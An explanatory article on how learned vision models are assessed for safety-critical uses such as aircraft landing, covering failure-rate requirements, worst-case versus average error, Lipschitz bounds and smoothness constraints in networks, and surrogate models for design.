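# Mathematical properties of AI models and their suitability for safety-critical engineering

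## What does an engineer need to know about a learned model before relying on it?

A learned model is a function from inputs to outputs whose parameters are fitted to data. Models for images are usually neural networks, which are long chains of simple arithmetic steps with anywhere from a few thousand to many billions of adjustable numbers. Engineers want to use learned models in cars, trains, aircraft and medical devices. Some of these uses are safety-critical, meaning that a failure can kill or injure people or cause serious damage. For those uses, someone has to show that the model performs well on average, and also that it fails rarely and in ways the rest of the system can handle.

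*Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (Delseny, Gabreau et al., 2021), a white paper from a working group of aircraft, car and railway engineers, describes several real advantages of learned models. They can handle perception tasks, such as recognising objects, that most people considered intractable for hand-written code, and once trained they can quickly exploit correlations in huge data sets. They can also serve as "virtual sensors", which infer a physical quantity from other measurements and so replace or back up an instrument. A surrogate model is similar, and quickly approximates the result of a slow simulation or a costly measurement.

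Vision-based landing involves most of the difficulties of relying on a learned model. A camera photographs the runway, and software uses the picture to work out where the aircraft is. *Robust Validation to Geometric Perturbations for Autonomous Pose Estimation* (Theau and Ducoffe, 2026) describes it as a backup for satellite navigation and for the instrument landing system, the radio beams that guide aircraft down. *LARD 2.0* (Bougacha, Delhomme and colleagues, 2026) sets out a three-stage design. One network draws a box around the runway, a second stage finds the runway's corners inside the box, and ordinary geometry then converts the corners into the aircraft's pose (its position and orientation). The last stage needs no learning because the true coordinates of the corners are on record.

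### Fitting a function to examples

Write $x$ for a picture, $y$ for the right answer (the label) and $f_\theta$ for the network with parameters $\theta$. A loss $\ell(f_\theta(x),y)$ is a number that grows with the error, for instance the squared distance in pixels between the estimated and the true corner. Training searches for parameters that make the average loss over $n$ examples small:

$$\hat\theta \approx \arg\min_\theta \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell\big(f_\theta(x_i),y_i\big)$$

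An engineer needs to know which loss a model was trained with. Valentin, Katz and colleagues (2025), in *Predictive Uncertainty for Runtime Assurance of a Real-Time Computer Vision-Based Landing System*, built a network that predicts the position of each runway corner and a standard deviation for it. Their loss divides the error by the predicted standard deviation, squares the result, and adds a term that grows with the standard deviation. This penalizes the network for predicting a standard deviation that is too small for the error or larger than necessary.

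The engineer cares about the expected loss $R(f)=\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P}[\ell(f(x),y)]$, where $P$ is the distribution of pictures in service. The average loss on the training data tends to be lower than $R(f)$, because the fitting procedure chose the parameters to make it small. The difference between the two is called the generalisation gap. Developers therefore keep some examples, the test data, out of training. If these are independent draws from $P$, their average loss is an unbiased estimate of $R(f)$.

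Test images can easily fail to be independent of each other or of the training images. Successive frames of one landing approach are nearly identical, so a thousand of them carry much less information than frames from a thousand separate approaches. If pictures of the same airport appear in both the training and test sets, a model can score well by memorising the airport. Bougacha and colleagues generated about 110,000 pictures from five virtual globes and flight simulators, and therefore put about half of the airports in the training set and kept the other half for testing.

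Sampling from the right $P$ is harder. When the same team trained a network only on pictures from the X-Plane flight simulator, the network did well on new X-Plane pictures and poorly on those from the other four sources. This is distribution shift, a difference between the data used to develop a model and the data it receives in use. The full test set has a milder version of the problem. The team drew positions uniformly from the permitted range, in good weather, whereas real approaches cluster around the centreline, so the test average covers a different mix of approaches from the one airlines fly.

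Delseny and colleagues divide a model's error by its source. Approximation error occurs when no function in the chosen family matches the truth, estimation error when the finite sample points to the wrong member of the family, and optimisation error when the fitting procedure stops short of the best fit. More data mainly helps with estimation error. An average error, however well measured, does not show which inputs produce large errors.

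### Hazards, failure rates and requirements

Conventional safety engineering starts with possible harms and works back to what could cause them. The US National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) defines risk as a function of the frequency and severity of harm, and calls a system safe when its risk is below a level that society tolerates. Engineers list the hazards, grade each by severity, and set a tolerable failure rate for each grade.

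*Hazard* here means a state of the system in its surroundings that can lead to harm. *Reconciling Safety Measurement and Dynamic Assurance* (2024) gives the example of an aircraft that uses a camera to steer itself along a runway centreline, on wet ground at dusk. If the controller has a fault or the camera cannot pick out the markings, the aircraft can drift beyond its permitted sideways offset. This drift is the hazard, and it can lead to an accident in which the aircraft runs off the side of the runway.

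In the United States, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) sets a probability limit for each grade of failure. The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024) allows a major failure condition, such as one that significantly cuts safety margins, an average probability on the order of $10^{-5}$ per flight hour or less. The limit is $10^{-7}$ for a hazardous condition, which might kill or seriously injure a few people, and $10^{-9}$ for a catastrophic one, which means multiple deaths and usually the loss of the aircraft. At $10^{-9}$, nobody should expect the event in the whole service life of all aircraft of that type. The FAA also requires that no single failure cause a catastrophe.

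Aircraft engineers do not measure one-in-a-billion failure rates by flying. The FAA concedes that exhaustive testing may be impossible for complex systems, and instead accepts "development assurance", a disciplined process that becomes more rigorous as the severity of failure rises. Engineers break the safety requirements into smaller ones until each corresponds to a piece of code, then review and test that code against its requirement. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) report in *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* that no accident of a modern aircraft came from a failure to verify software against its requirements. The accidents came from wrong or missing requirements, as in the Boeing 737 MAX crashes, where the design did not deal with the failure of a single angle-of-attack sensor.

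All of this holds only inside the operational design domain (ODD), the stated range of conditions in which a system is meant to work. In the ODD that Bougacha and colleagues give for the landing camera, the aircraft must be between 6,000 m and 280 m before the runway threshold, within 3° of the centreline on either side, and on a vertical path angle between 1.8° and 5.2°. It may bank up to 30° beyond 4,500 m but no more than 10° inside 2,500 m. The weather must be good, and the runway must have standard threshold markings.

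An aircraft can check its bank angle with instruments, but it may need another learned model to judge whether the view is clear enough, and the National Academies point out that such a check has its own error rate. A network's behaviour also does not change sharply at the boundary of its operational design domain (ODD). Bougacha and colleagues trained a detector only on runways seen from inside the ODD, and it still found 4,632 of the 8,178 test runways seen from just outside, so a successful detection is poor evidence that the aircraft is inside the ODD.

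### When examples replace the specification

In hand-written navigation software, engineers turn a requirement such as "compute the distance to the threshold" into a formula and then into code, and a reviewer can check each step. With a neural network, they express the requirement as a set of labelled pictures, and training fits millions of numbers to those pictures. None of these numbers implements a particular requirement, so a reviewer can trace the requirement only as far as the data set.

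Bloomfield and Rushby argue that learned models undermine two steps of the conventional process, specifying how the system should work and verifying that it does, because both depend on understanding the mechanism in every circumstance. In *Safe AI*, Rueß and Burton (2022) argue that autonomous systems in open surroundings also undermine three other assumptions of safety engineering: that a responsible human can take over, that behaviour is deterministic enough to test, and that the operating context is well defined.

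An aircraft has one true position, so an engineer can require a landing camera system to estimate it with "error below 50 m throughout the operational design domain (ODD)". But that requirement is in metres and degrees, while the model takes pixels, and nobody can specify every image the camera might produce from positions in the ODD, with wet tarmac, fresh paint, long shadows or a maintenance truck on the verge. A pedestrian detector is even harder to specify, because nobody can define the right answer in terms of pixels either.

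According to the National Academies, training data specify what a learned component should do, and that specification is always incomplete because nobody can collect every possible input. Safety then depends on an assumption of smoothness, meaning that for an input between training examples, the output should lie between their labels. If the training set has pictures taken from 3,000 m and 3,100 m, the model should output roughly 3,050 m for a picture taken from 3,050 m. Engineers make the same assumption when they test a wing at several loads and trust it at the loads in between, but they can justify it with physics. Fitting a network does not by itself justify the assumption, and the National Academies add that some learning algorithms have inherent difficulty with smoothness. The Lipschitz constant quantifies smoothness as the largest ratio of output change to input change over a region.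 Adversarial examples, which are inputs deliberately changed slightly to make a model err, show how badly the assumption can fail.

The argument seems right, but it depends on what "between" means. Averaging the two runway photographs pixel by pixel gives a double exposure that no camera in flight will produce. The intermediate cases that matter for landing differ in distance, bank angle and light, so smoothness in pixels and smoothness in flight conditions are separate properties. Sometimes the correct behaviour also includes a jump. When several candidate runways are in view, the software picks the one with the highest confidence score, so its answer switches abruptly when two scores cross. Theau and Ducoffe had to assume that this choice stays fixed before they could treat the position error as a smooth function of the flight conditions. A smooth function can also be wrong everywhere,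 as can happen with one that returns 3,000 m for every input.

### Average-case, worst-case and dynamic claims

Without the trace, the safety case has to rest largely on claims about how the function behaves. There are three kinds of claim, and none can replace another. Let $e(x)$ be the position error on picture $x$. An average-case claim bounds the expected error over a distribution $P$ of pictures: $\mathbb{E}_{x\sim P}[e(x)]\le\varepsilon$. A worst-case claim bounds the error on every input in a stated set $S$, however rare or contrived: $e(x)\le\varepsilon$ for all $x\in S$. A dynamic claim covers repeated use of the model over time. The aircraft in state $s_t$ takes a picture, the model's estimate sets the controls, and the controls lead to state $s_{t+1}$. The claim is that $s_t$ stays within safe limits throughout.

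Theau and Ducoffe's experiments show that a model's worst-case error can be much larger than its typical error. Over 1,000 pictures, their landing pipeline had a median position error of 201 m, about 6% in relative terms. With perfect corner positions, the same geometry gave an error of 70 m. For each of 100 pictures, they then searched for the camera roll and image contrast that made the error largest. Rolling the camera does not move the aircraft, so the correct position stays the same. Within two seconds of computing per picture, the search raised the median error above 1,000 m, their limit for safe operation, using at most 10° of added roll and contrast factors between 0.7 and 1.4.

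Some of those failures should count for less. The researchers scored a failure to find the runway as a 5,000 m error, but this is arguably the safer way to fail because software can detect it. The pictures also already included the aircraft's bank, so the added roll could take a close-range picture outside the ODD. Even so, the median error on ordinary pictures gave no warning of these failures. Neither did a weak search using the standard gradient method, which follows the slope of the error uphill. It stalled at around 500 m and did worse than random sampling. A search can therefore refute a worst-case claim by finding a counterexample, but the claim remains unproven if the search finds none.

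Guaranteeing a learned model's behaviour takes a certificate, a proof that its output stays within stated limits for every input in a stated set. The set of all possible pictures cannot be written down, so Santa Cruz and Shoukry (2023), in *Certified Vision-based State Estimation for Autonomous Landing Systems using Reachability Analysis*, model the camera's geometry and derive error bounds for the pictures such a camera would take. *Perception with Guarantees* (2026) tests a similar idea on 100 simulated landing poses. The certified region contained the true pose every time, although the pose becomes ambiguous from far away, where many pictures look alike. Such a proof does not cover rain on the lens unless the camera model includes it.

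A model can also have a smaller worst-case error than another method but a larger typical error. *Correct-by-Construction Vision-based Pose Estimation using Geometric Generative Models* (2026) compares a certified estimator with EPnP, a conventional method that computes the pose from matched points. In a test with a road sign, the certified estimator had a median position error of 57 mm, against 4.9 mm for EPnP. But its largest position error was 339 mm, against 564 mm for EPnP, and its largest rotation error was 11.5°, against 82°. EPnP also returned an answer for only 82% of the poses. An engineer who ranked the two by median error would choose EPnP, which is probably the wrong choice for a landing aircraft.

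Neither kind of claim shows how a model will behave in a control loop. TaxiNet is a network that helps steer an aircraft along a runway using camera images. Boeing's main requirement, according to *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System* (2020), was that the aircraft always stay within 1.5 m of the centreline. Chakraborty, Gupta and Bansal (2024), in *Enhancing Safety and Robustness of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis*, put TaxiNet in a simulated Cessna moving at 5 m/s and computed the starting positions from which the aircraft would leave the runway within ten seconds.

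Some of those positions were too close to the edge for the aircraft to turn back in time, and a more accurate estimate would hardly have helped. From another start, in morning light, the network mistook a painted side stripe for the centreline and the controller steered the aircraft off the runway. At night the stripe was barely visible, and the aircraft taxied safely from the same start. Elsewhere on the runway, darkness hid the centreline, so the aircraft taxied safely in the morning but left the runway at night. The effect of errors in a control loop depends on their pattern over time. An error of two metres that changes sign from picture to picture mostly cancels out in the steering, while the same error held for several seconds can put the aircraft on the grass. *Refining Perception Contracts* (2023) applies the same kind of analysis to landing, using the actual perception code in a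 simulated approach.

Aviation's limit of $10^{-9}$ is an average number of catastrophic failures per flight hour, whereas a model's test score is an average error, in metres or pixels, over a set of images. To work out a catastrophe rate from a test score, an engineer needs to know how often a bad estimate leads to a bad trajectory and how severe the outcome is. Ordinary training ignores severity, and the National Academies suggest weighting errors by the severity of their consequences.

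What an engineer needs to know also depends on how the model is used. Bloomfield and Rushby note that the FAA certifies aircraft, engines and propellers but never software on its own, because the hazards lie in the software's surroundings. A landing network that cross-checks a working radio beam, with two pilots watching, carries far less risk than the same network guiding the aircraft alone. Chakraborty and colleagues' study contains a second learned model, which maps the dangerous starting positions. Computing the map took about 15 hours, compared with about 19 hours for a conventional grid method and an estimated 70 days for simulating a million trajectories one by one. If the map is wrong about some position, an engineer can rerun that case in the simulator before anything moves, whereas an error in the steering network reaches the controls at once.

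## How is the smoothness of a neural network measured and enforced?

A function $f$ is Lipschitz on a region $S$ if some finite number $L$ satisfies

$$\|f(x)-f(x')\|\le L\,\|x-x'\|\quad\text{for all }x,x'\in S.$$

The smallest such $L$ is the Lipschitz constant of $f$ on $S$. It is global if $S$ contains every possible input and local if $S$ is a limited region, such as a small ball around one picture. If a distance estimator has a constant of 200 m per unit of picture change, changing the picture by 0.1 units moves the estimate by at most 20 m.

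The global Lipschitz constant depends on the network's steepest point over all possible inputs, even if that point is a noise pattern no camera will ever produce. A network can therefore have a very large global constant even if its output changes only slightly in response to small changes in ordinary pictures. A local constant avoids this overestimate but applies only within its region.

For a differentiable function with one output, the Lipschitz constant on a convex region equals the largest norm of the gradient there (Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan, 2026, *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning*). This is because the change in output between $x$ and $x'$ is the sum of the small changes along the straight line joining them, and each small change is at most the largest gradient norm times the length of the step. With several outputs, the Jacobian (the matrix of partial derivatives) replaces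 the gradient, and its norm is the largest factor by which it stretches a vector.

A Lipschitz constant means little without its norm and units. For example, a colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels contains 150,528 numbers. The function that adds them up has a constant of 150,528 if the size of an input change is the largest change in any one number, about 388 if it is the Euclidean length, and 1 if it is the sum of the absolute changes. Storing pixel values from 0 to 255 instead of 0 to 1 divides the constant by 255. If a model takes altitude in metres and bank angle in degrees, the Euclidean norm counts one metre the same as one degree unless the engineer rescales them.

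### Continuous, Lipschitz and differentiable

Continuity only rules out jumps. The function $\sqrt{x}$ is continuous on $[0,1]$, but its slope grows without limit near zero, so it has no Lipschitz constant there. The function $|x|$ has Lipschitz constant 1 but no derivative at its corner at zero. The function $x^2$ has continuous derivatives of every order, but it is Lipschitz only on bounded regions because its slope keeps growing.

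The same distinctions apply to activation functions, the simple nonlinear steps between a network's linear layers. The most common is ReLU, which returns $\max(0,x)$. A ReLU network is piecewise linear, so it is Lipschitz, but its derivative jumps where the pieces meet. The functions tanh and GELU have continuous derivatives of every order. Luo and colleagues give Lipschitz constants of 1 for ReLU and tanh, 1/4 for the sigmoid and about 1.13 for GELU, so GELU is smoother than ReLU in the strict sense but slightly more sensitive. Replacing ReLU with a smooth activation helps an engineer who needs derivatives, but it does not by itself make a network less sensitive.

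Software that computes slopes can also give wrong answers at creases. The function $\mathrm{ReLU}(x)-\mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$ equals $x$, so its slope is 1 everywhere, but a program that takes ReLU's slope at zero to be 1 will compute a slope of 2 at $x=0$.

A classifier's final answer jumps from one class to another, so a classifier cannot strictly be Lipschitz unless it always gives the same answer. Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) point out in *Lipschitz Thinking* that when people call a classifier Lipschitz, they mean that the scores it computes for each class before picking the highest are Lipschitz.

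### Multiplying the layers

The easiest way to bound a network's constant is to bound each layer and multiply. For a linear layer $Wx+b$, the bias $b$ cancels when we subtract two outputs, so the output change is $W(x-x')$. The largest factor by which $W$ can stretch a vector is its spectral norm $\|W\|_2$, which equals its largest singular value. If the activations have constant 1, a change that enters a network of $K$ layers can grow by at most $\|W_1\|_2$, then $\|W_2\|_2$, and so on:

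$$\mathrm{Lip}(f)\le\prod_{k=1}^{K}\|W_k\|_2 .$$

This product bound is always valid but often far too large. For example, a small network can compute $|x|$ as $\mathrm{ReLU}(x)+\mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$. Its first layer turns $x$ into the pair $(x,-x)$, and its last layer adds the two ReLU outputs. Each layer has spectral norm $\sqrt2$, so the product is 2, although the true Lipschitz constant is 1. The spectral norms include both members of the pair, but ReLU always sets one of them to zero.

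A chain of ten such blocks still computes $|x|$, because taking the absolute value again changes nothing, so its Lipschitz constant is still 1. But the product bound is $2^{10}=1{,}024$. Merging neighbouring linear layers does not tighten the bound, because each merged matrix has norm 2 and the product is unchanged.

*Computable Lipschitz Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (2024) includes a similar test on ReLU networks that approximate $x^2$ and whose exact Lipschitz constant is known. When the weights were written in one particular way, all but one of the bounds tested grew exponentially.

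*The multiplicative Lipschitz bound as an inductive bias* (Kuang, Xu et al., 2026) traces the looseness of the product bound to several causes. One is dead neurons, which never switch on. If $y=\mathrm{ReLU}(1000x)$ and $z=\mathrm{ReLU}(-1000y)$, then $z$ is always zero, but the product bound is a million. Another cause is that dividing a ReLU neuron's incoming weights by a positive number and multiplying its outgoing weights by the same number leaves the function unchanged but can make the product bound arbitrarily large. A large product bound may therefore reflect how the weights are scaled rather than how the network behaves.

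Kuang and colleagues cite published cases in which the product bound was too large by factors from $10^2$ to more than $10^{20}$. For a 30-layer network, *ECLipsE-Gen-Local* (Xu and Sivaranjani, 2025) reports a product bound of $3.07\times10^{10}$ and a gradient norm of 0.0015 at the centre of the region studied. The gradient norm holds only at that point, but the product bound is too large for an engineer to use.

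### Tighter estimates

Even the product bound requires the spectral norm of each layer, which takes a lot of computation to find exactly for large matrices. Power iteration approximates it. The method starts with a random vector, multiplies it by $W$ and then by $W^\top$, rescales it to length 1, and repeats. The vector turns towards the direction that $W$ stretches most. The estimate approaches the true norm from below, so a program that stops after a few rounds may report a value slightly too small to be a true bound.

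LipSDP, which Fazlyab and colleagues introduced in 2019, tightens the bound by using what we know about the activations. Take a network with one hidden layer, $f(x)=W_1\,\rho(W_0x+b_0)+b_1$, and two inputs that differ by $\Delta x$. Let $\Delta v=W_0\Delta x$ be the change entering the activations and $\Delta a$ the change leaving them. ReLU's slope lies between 0 and 1, so each neuron's output moves in the same direction as its input and no further. In symbols, $\Delta a_i(\Delta v_i-\Delta a_i)\ge0$ for each neuron $i$. Now look for a number $\gamma$ and non-negative multipliers $\lambda_i$ such that, for all vectors $\Delta x$ and $\Delta a$,

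$$\gamma\|\Delta x\|^2-\|W_1\Delta a\|^2\;\ge\;2\sum_i\lambda_i\,\Delta a_i(\Delta v_i-\Delta a_i).$$

In a real network the right-hand side is never negative, so $\|W_1\Delta a\|^2\le\gamma\|\Delta x\|^2$ and the Lipschitz constant is at most $\sqrt\gamma$. Finding the smallest $\gamma$ is a semidefinite program, a type of optimisation problem in which some matrix must have no negative eigenvalues. Standard solvers handle problems of moderate size well.

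LipSDP is exact for the $|x|$ block. With $\gamma=\lambda_1=\lambda_2=1$, the left side minus the right side is $(\Delta x-\Delta a_1+\Delta a_2)^2$, which is never negative, so LipSDP gives a constant of 1. Multiplying the results for ten blocks also gives 1 instead of 1,024.

LipSDP's multipliers must form a diagonal matrix, with one multiplier for each neuron. The original version allowed a full matrix, but *A Scalable Approach for Safe and Robust Learning via Lipschitz-Constrained Networks* (2025) notes that this version has counterexamples, so anyone using an old implementation should check which version it contains. LipSDP also leaves out the biases, which Kuang and colleagues show can determine whether a function is steep or flat. *Improved Scalable Lipschitz Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (2025) finds that methods like LipSDP scale much worse than the product bound for the deep,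 wide networks that people use in practice.

Xu and Sivaranjani split the large problem into a sequence of small ones, one per layer, so computing time grows in proportion to depth. Kuang and colleagues tried ECLipsE, an earlier version of this method, on a three-layer network that classifies handwritten digits. The product bound was 26.78, and ECLipsE lowered it to 17.88 in just under five minutes. Rescaling the neurons to make the product as small as possible gave 21.94 in 31 seconds. More than half of the improvement on this small network thus came from removing the effect of an arbitrary choice of scale in the weights.

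Local methods tighten the bound more by considering only inputs in a chosen region. They work out, layer by layer, the range of values that can reach each neuron from that region. Some ReLU neurons are on throughout the region and have slope 1, and others are off throughout and have slope 0, so only the remaining neurons have an uncertain slope. In the $|x|$ block with inputs between 1 and 2, one neuron is always on and the other always off, so the block reduces to $x$. For Xu and Sivaranjani's 30-layer network, the bound fell by many orders of magnitude as the region shrank, and approached the gradient norm of 0.0015 when the region was small enough. Those bounds hold at every point in the region, unlike the gradient at its centre.

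### Why exact answers are hard and samples fall short

In a ReLU network, the gradient is the same everywhere within a flat piece, so finding the exact Lipschitz constant means finding the steepest piece. Each piece corresponds to a pattern of neurons that are on or off, and $n$ neurons have $2^n$ patterns. Many of those patterns cannot occur for any input, and deciding which can is itself a hard problem. Virmaux and Scaman proved in 2018 that computing the constant is NP-hard, which means that no known algorithm solves every case in time polynomial in the network's size. Luo and colleagues also cite a 2020 result by Jordan and Dimakis that, under a standard assumption in complexity theory, no efficient algorithm can even approximate the constant well in general. Exact solvers exist for small networks.

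Sampling takes much less computation: the gradient is computed at many inputs, and the largest norm is kept. The true Lipschitz constant is at least that large, but it may be much larger because the samples may miss the steepest spot. For example, a function on $[0,1]$ that is flat except for one ramp, where it rises by 1 over a width of 0.001, has a constant of at least 1,000. A hundred random samples will miss the ramp about 90% of the time and give an estimate of zero. Narrow ramps are even easier to miss when the input has thousands of pixels instead of one number.

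The CLEVER method fits a statistical distribution to the largest sampled gradients and extrapolates to the maximum. The resulting estimate is better, but still not a bound.

### Penalties during training

The simplest way to make a network smoother is to penalise steepness in the training loss. A gradient penalty adds the squared size of the Jacobian at each training example:

$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\Big[\ell(f_\theta(x_i),y_i)+\mu\,\|J_{f_\theta}(x_i)\|^2\Big].$$

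The weight $\mu$ controls how strongly training favours flatness over accuracy. Xu and Sivaranjani trained two digit classifiers with the same architecture, one with a Jacobian penalty, and both reached at least 98% accuracy. The penalised network had smaller local Lipschitz constants, and attacks caused it to misclassify digits less often at every attack size tested. However, the penalty applies only at the training examples, so the network can still be steep between them.

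Kuang and colleagues penalise the product bound, which holds for every input. They raise the penalty weight $\mu$ when the bound is above its target and lower it when the bound is below. A network usually has many sets of weights that compute nearly the same function, and the penalty steers training towards a set with a small product, which also makes the bound tighter. The very large numbers above came from networks trained without such a penalty.

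### Building the limit into the layers

Spectral normalisation directly limits each layer's Lipschitz constant. At each training step, the program estimates the layer's spectral norm by power iteration, divides the weights by it, and runs the layer with the divided weights. The gradient passes back through the division, so the update accounts for it. After training, the program can store the divided weights so that the network runs as fast as an ordinary one. If the norm estimates are accurate, every layer has a Lipschitz constant of 1, so the whole network has a constant of at most 1.

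The drawback is that dividing by the largest singular value also shrinks all the others. A layer that stretches three directions by factors of 10, 1 and 0.1 ends up with factors of 1, 0.1 and 0.01, and after several such layers little remains of a signal in the weaker directions. In the chain of ten $|x|$ blocks, normalising each layer divides each block's output by 2, so the chain computes $|x|/1{,}024$. The chain's true Lipschitz constant was 1 before normalisation, but because the product bound is loose, normalising makes the function almost flat.

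Orthogonal layers avoid this loss. An orthogonal matrix has every singular value equal to 1, so it rotates or reflects its input and preserves all distances. Brau and colleagues describe three ways to obtain one:

- Add a penalty on $\|W^\top W-I\|^2$, which is zero only for orthogonal columns. This brings the weights close to orthogonal but does not guarantee it.
- Let training adjust an unrestricted matrix $\theta$ and use $W=\exp(\theta-\theta^\top)$, which is orthogonal for every $\theta$. In two dimensions, this formula gives a rotation, and $\theta$ sets the angle.
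- Start with an orthogonal matrix and change the optimiser so that every update is itself a rotation.

*Orthogonium* (2026) is an open software library that collects many of these layers.

The choice of activation also matters, because ReLU discards negative values and so wastes much of a tight Lipschitz budget. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) instead takes the absolute value of some channels and leaves the rest unchanged. With absolute value activations, the ten-block chain needs only weights of 1, and its product bound equals its true Lipschitz constant.

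Convolutions, the sliding filters common in image networks, are harder to constrain. Hu and colleagues prove that a single-channel filter with wrap-around edges preserves all distances only if it has exactly one non-zero entry, equal to 1 or −1, which means it only shifts the picture. LipNeXt therefore mixes the channels with an orthogonal matrix, shifts some of them by one position, mixes back, and repeats. Its fast approximation to the matrix exponential introduces small errors, so the program resets each matrix to the nearest orthogonal one after every pass through the training data. An engineer who needs a constant of exactly 1 should check the final stored weights, not just the design.

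### What smoothness costs in accuracy

Hu and colleagues compare LipNeXt with earlier 1-Lipschitz networks, including BRONet from 2025. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 contain small images in 10 and 100 classes, and ImageNet contains larger photographs in 1,000 classes.

| Test | BRONet, % correct | LipNeXt, % correct |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 81.6 | 85.0 |
| CIFAR-10 with extra generated pictures | 87.2 | 92.7 |
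| CIFAR-100 | 54.3 | 57.4 |
| ImageNet | 49.3 | 57.0 |

Unconstrained classifiers passed 95% on CIFAR-10 and 80% on ImageNet before 2020, so constrained classifiers still trail them by a wide margin on ImageNet. Much of LipNeXt's lead over BRONet comes from size. Its ImageNet version has 2 billion parameters, while BRONet's has 86 million. When the two models are about the same size, LipNeXt scores 81.5% on CIFAR-10, nearly the same as BRONet. Theory also suggests that fitting data smoothly takes many more parameters than just fitting it.

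The limit on the constant only partly explains the accuracy gap. Dividing all of a classifier's scores by a number greater than 1 lowers its Lipschitz constant without changing which class scores highest. Any classifier with a finite constant can therefore be rescaled to have a constant of 1 and still make exactly the same decisions. Accuracy falls because the winning score must also lead by a wide margin for a small constant to certify that small input changes cannot alter the answer.

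LipNeXt's results support this. Hu and colleagues trained the 2-billion-parameter network twice, with a Lipschitz constant of at most 1 both times. When they trained it to resist changes of Euclidean length 36/255, it classified 57.0% of ImageNet pictures correctly. When they trained it for length 1, about seven times larger, it classified 41.0% correctly. A change of length 36/255 spread evenly over a CIFAR-10 picture alters each colour value by less than one of its 255 steps. The specialised layers probably reduce accuracy too, but Hu and colleagues did not train an unconstrained version of the same network, so their results don't show by how much.

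On easy tasks, enforcing smoothness can reduce accuracy very little. Kuang and colleagues trained digit classifiers with six methods and limits from 10 to 100, and test accuracy always stayed between 98.05% and 98.79%.

The output of a model that estimates a physical quantity can't be rescaled in this way, because dividing a distance in metres by ten makes it wrong. Kuang and colleagues' autoencoders are closer to this case. An autoencoder compresses a picture to a few numbers and then reconstructs it, so its output has to match the input in scale. With the constant limited to 1, seven existing types of network did no better, or barely better, than principal component analysis, a purely linear method. A new type with sine and cosine activations reduced the error on the training pictures by 12 to 24% compared with the linear method, so the limit evidently allowed a lower error than the existing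 types achieved. For engineers who want a smooth landing estimator, this experiment is a stronger warning than the digit classifiers, although both used small, simple pictures.

### Why attention has no global constant

Transformers, the networks behind large language models and many vision systems, break the product bound's assumption that each layer's steepness has a fixed limit. They split the input into tokens, such as words or patches of a picture. An attention layer replaces each token with a weighted average of all the tokens, after some linear transformations. It computes the weights by taking the dot product of each pair of tokens and applying softmax, a function that turns these scores into positive weights that sum to 1. The input determines both the weights and the values being averaged, so the layer's steepness grows with the size of the input.

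Take three tokens that are single numbers, $a$, $R$ and $-R$, and set all the layer's own weights to 1. When $a=0$, all three dot products for the first token are zero, so it gives each token weight 1/3 and its output is 0. If $a$ rises slightly, weight moves from $-R$ to $R$. The slope of the first token's output with respect to $a$ works out as

$$\frac{2R^2+1}{3}.$$

It is 1 for $R=1$, 67 for $R=10$ and 6,667 for $R=100$. No finite constant covers every $R$. Kim and colleagues proved the general result in 2021.

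On bounded inputs, attention does have a finite constant. Luo and colleagues quote a bound by Castin and colleagues for $n$ tokens in a ball of radius $\delta$ around zero:

$$\mathrm{Lip}\le\sqrt3\,\|W_V\|_2\sqrt{\|A\|_2^2\,\delta^4(4n+1)+n}.$$

Here $W_V$ transforms the values and $A$ combines the matrices used to compute the dot products. For large $\delta$, the bound grows roughly as $\delta^2\sqrt n$. Doubling a camera's resolution in each direction, with patches of the same size, quadruples the number of tokens and about doubles the bound.

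Pixel values have a limited range, which bounds the gain of a vision transformer's first attention layer. The range of inputs to later layers depends on what the earlier layers produce. Transformers usually control that range with layer normalisation, which rescales each token to a standard spread, but Brau and colleagues note that this step's gain grows without limit as a token's values become nearly equal. Implementations add a small constant to prevent division by zero, which keeps the gain finite but possibly very large.

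Several remedies change the attention mechanism. One replaces the dot product with the negative squared distance between transformed tokens, although the resulting bound worsens as the sequence gets longer. LipsFormer uses a scaled cosine similarity, which depends on the angle between tokens and not their length, and replaces layer normalisation with simple centring. Others rescale the attention scores during training. LipNeXt drops attention and relies on its shifts. According to Brau and colleagues, no transformer yet has guarantees against input changes as large as those that 1-Lipschitz convolutional networks can withstand, and the remedies have been more useful for keeping training stable. For now, an engineer who needs a small proven Lipschitz constant has good reason to avoid standard attention.

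### What a small constant leaves open

An estimator that returns 3,000 m for every picture has the smallest possible Lipschitz constant, 0, but is useless. Brau and colleagues point out that if a classifier with a small constant is confidently wrong about an input, it is also wrong about all nearby inputs.

Accuracy can require a large Lipschitz constant. If two pictures are a distance $d$ apart and their correct answers differ by $D$, a model with an error of at most $\varepsilon$ on each must have a constant of at least $(D-2\varepsilon)/d$. For example, if pictures taken 5,000 m and 5,200 m from the runway differ by 2 units, a distance estimator with errors of at most 50 m needs a constant of at least 50 m per unit. Farther from the runway, the same 200 m changes the picture less, so the constant must be larger. A requirement that caps the constant below this level would rule out every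 accurate model.

Classifiers face the same problem where the correct class changes. A large painted cross marks a closed runway, but from a distance it covers only a few pixels. A correct classifier has to change its answer when only those pixels change. Engineers should therefore ask for small Lipschitz constants where the right answer changes slowly, and accept larger ones where it changes quickly.

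Even a network with a modest Lipschitz constant can make the camera-roll errors that Theau and Ducoffe found, because the constant only limits how much the output changes relative to the change in pixel values. Rolling the camera by 10° alters nearly every pixel near an edge in the scene, so the Euclidean distance between the original and rolled images is large, and the constant allows a large change in output. To limit these errors, an engineer would have to bound how fast the output changes per degree of roll, which means analysing the camera and network together as one function.

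## What does smoothness make possible in design and simulation?

Smoothness helps engineers most when they use a learned model as a surrogate, a fast approximation of a slow simulation. If the surrogate's gradients are accurate, engineers can use it to judge both how good a design is and how to improve it.

To build a surrogate, engineers choose a range of designs, run the full simulation on a sample of them and fit a network to the results. *CANTO* (2026) applies this method to a car body, with 400 airflow simulations for training and 100 for validation and testing. Each simulation divides the air into about 22 million cells and runs for 133,333 time steps.

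If 100 numbers describe the shape, finding the slope of the drag with respect to each number by simulation takes 101 runs, one for the original shape and one for each small change. Automatic differentiation, which also computes the slopes used in training, works backwards through the network's arithmetic and returns all 100 slopes in about the time it takes to evaluate the network a few times. An optimiser then changes the shape slightly in the direction that lowers the drag fastest, and the process repeats.

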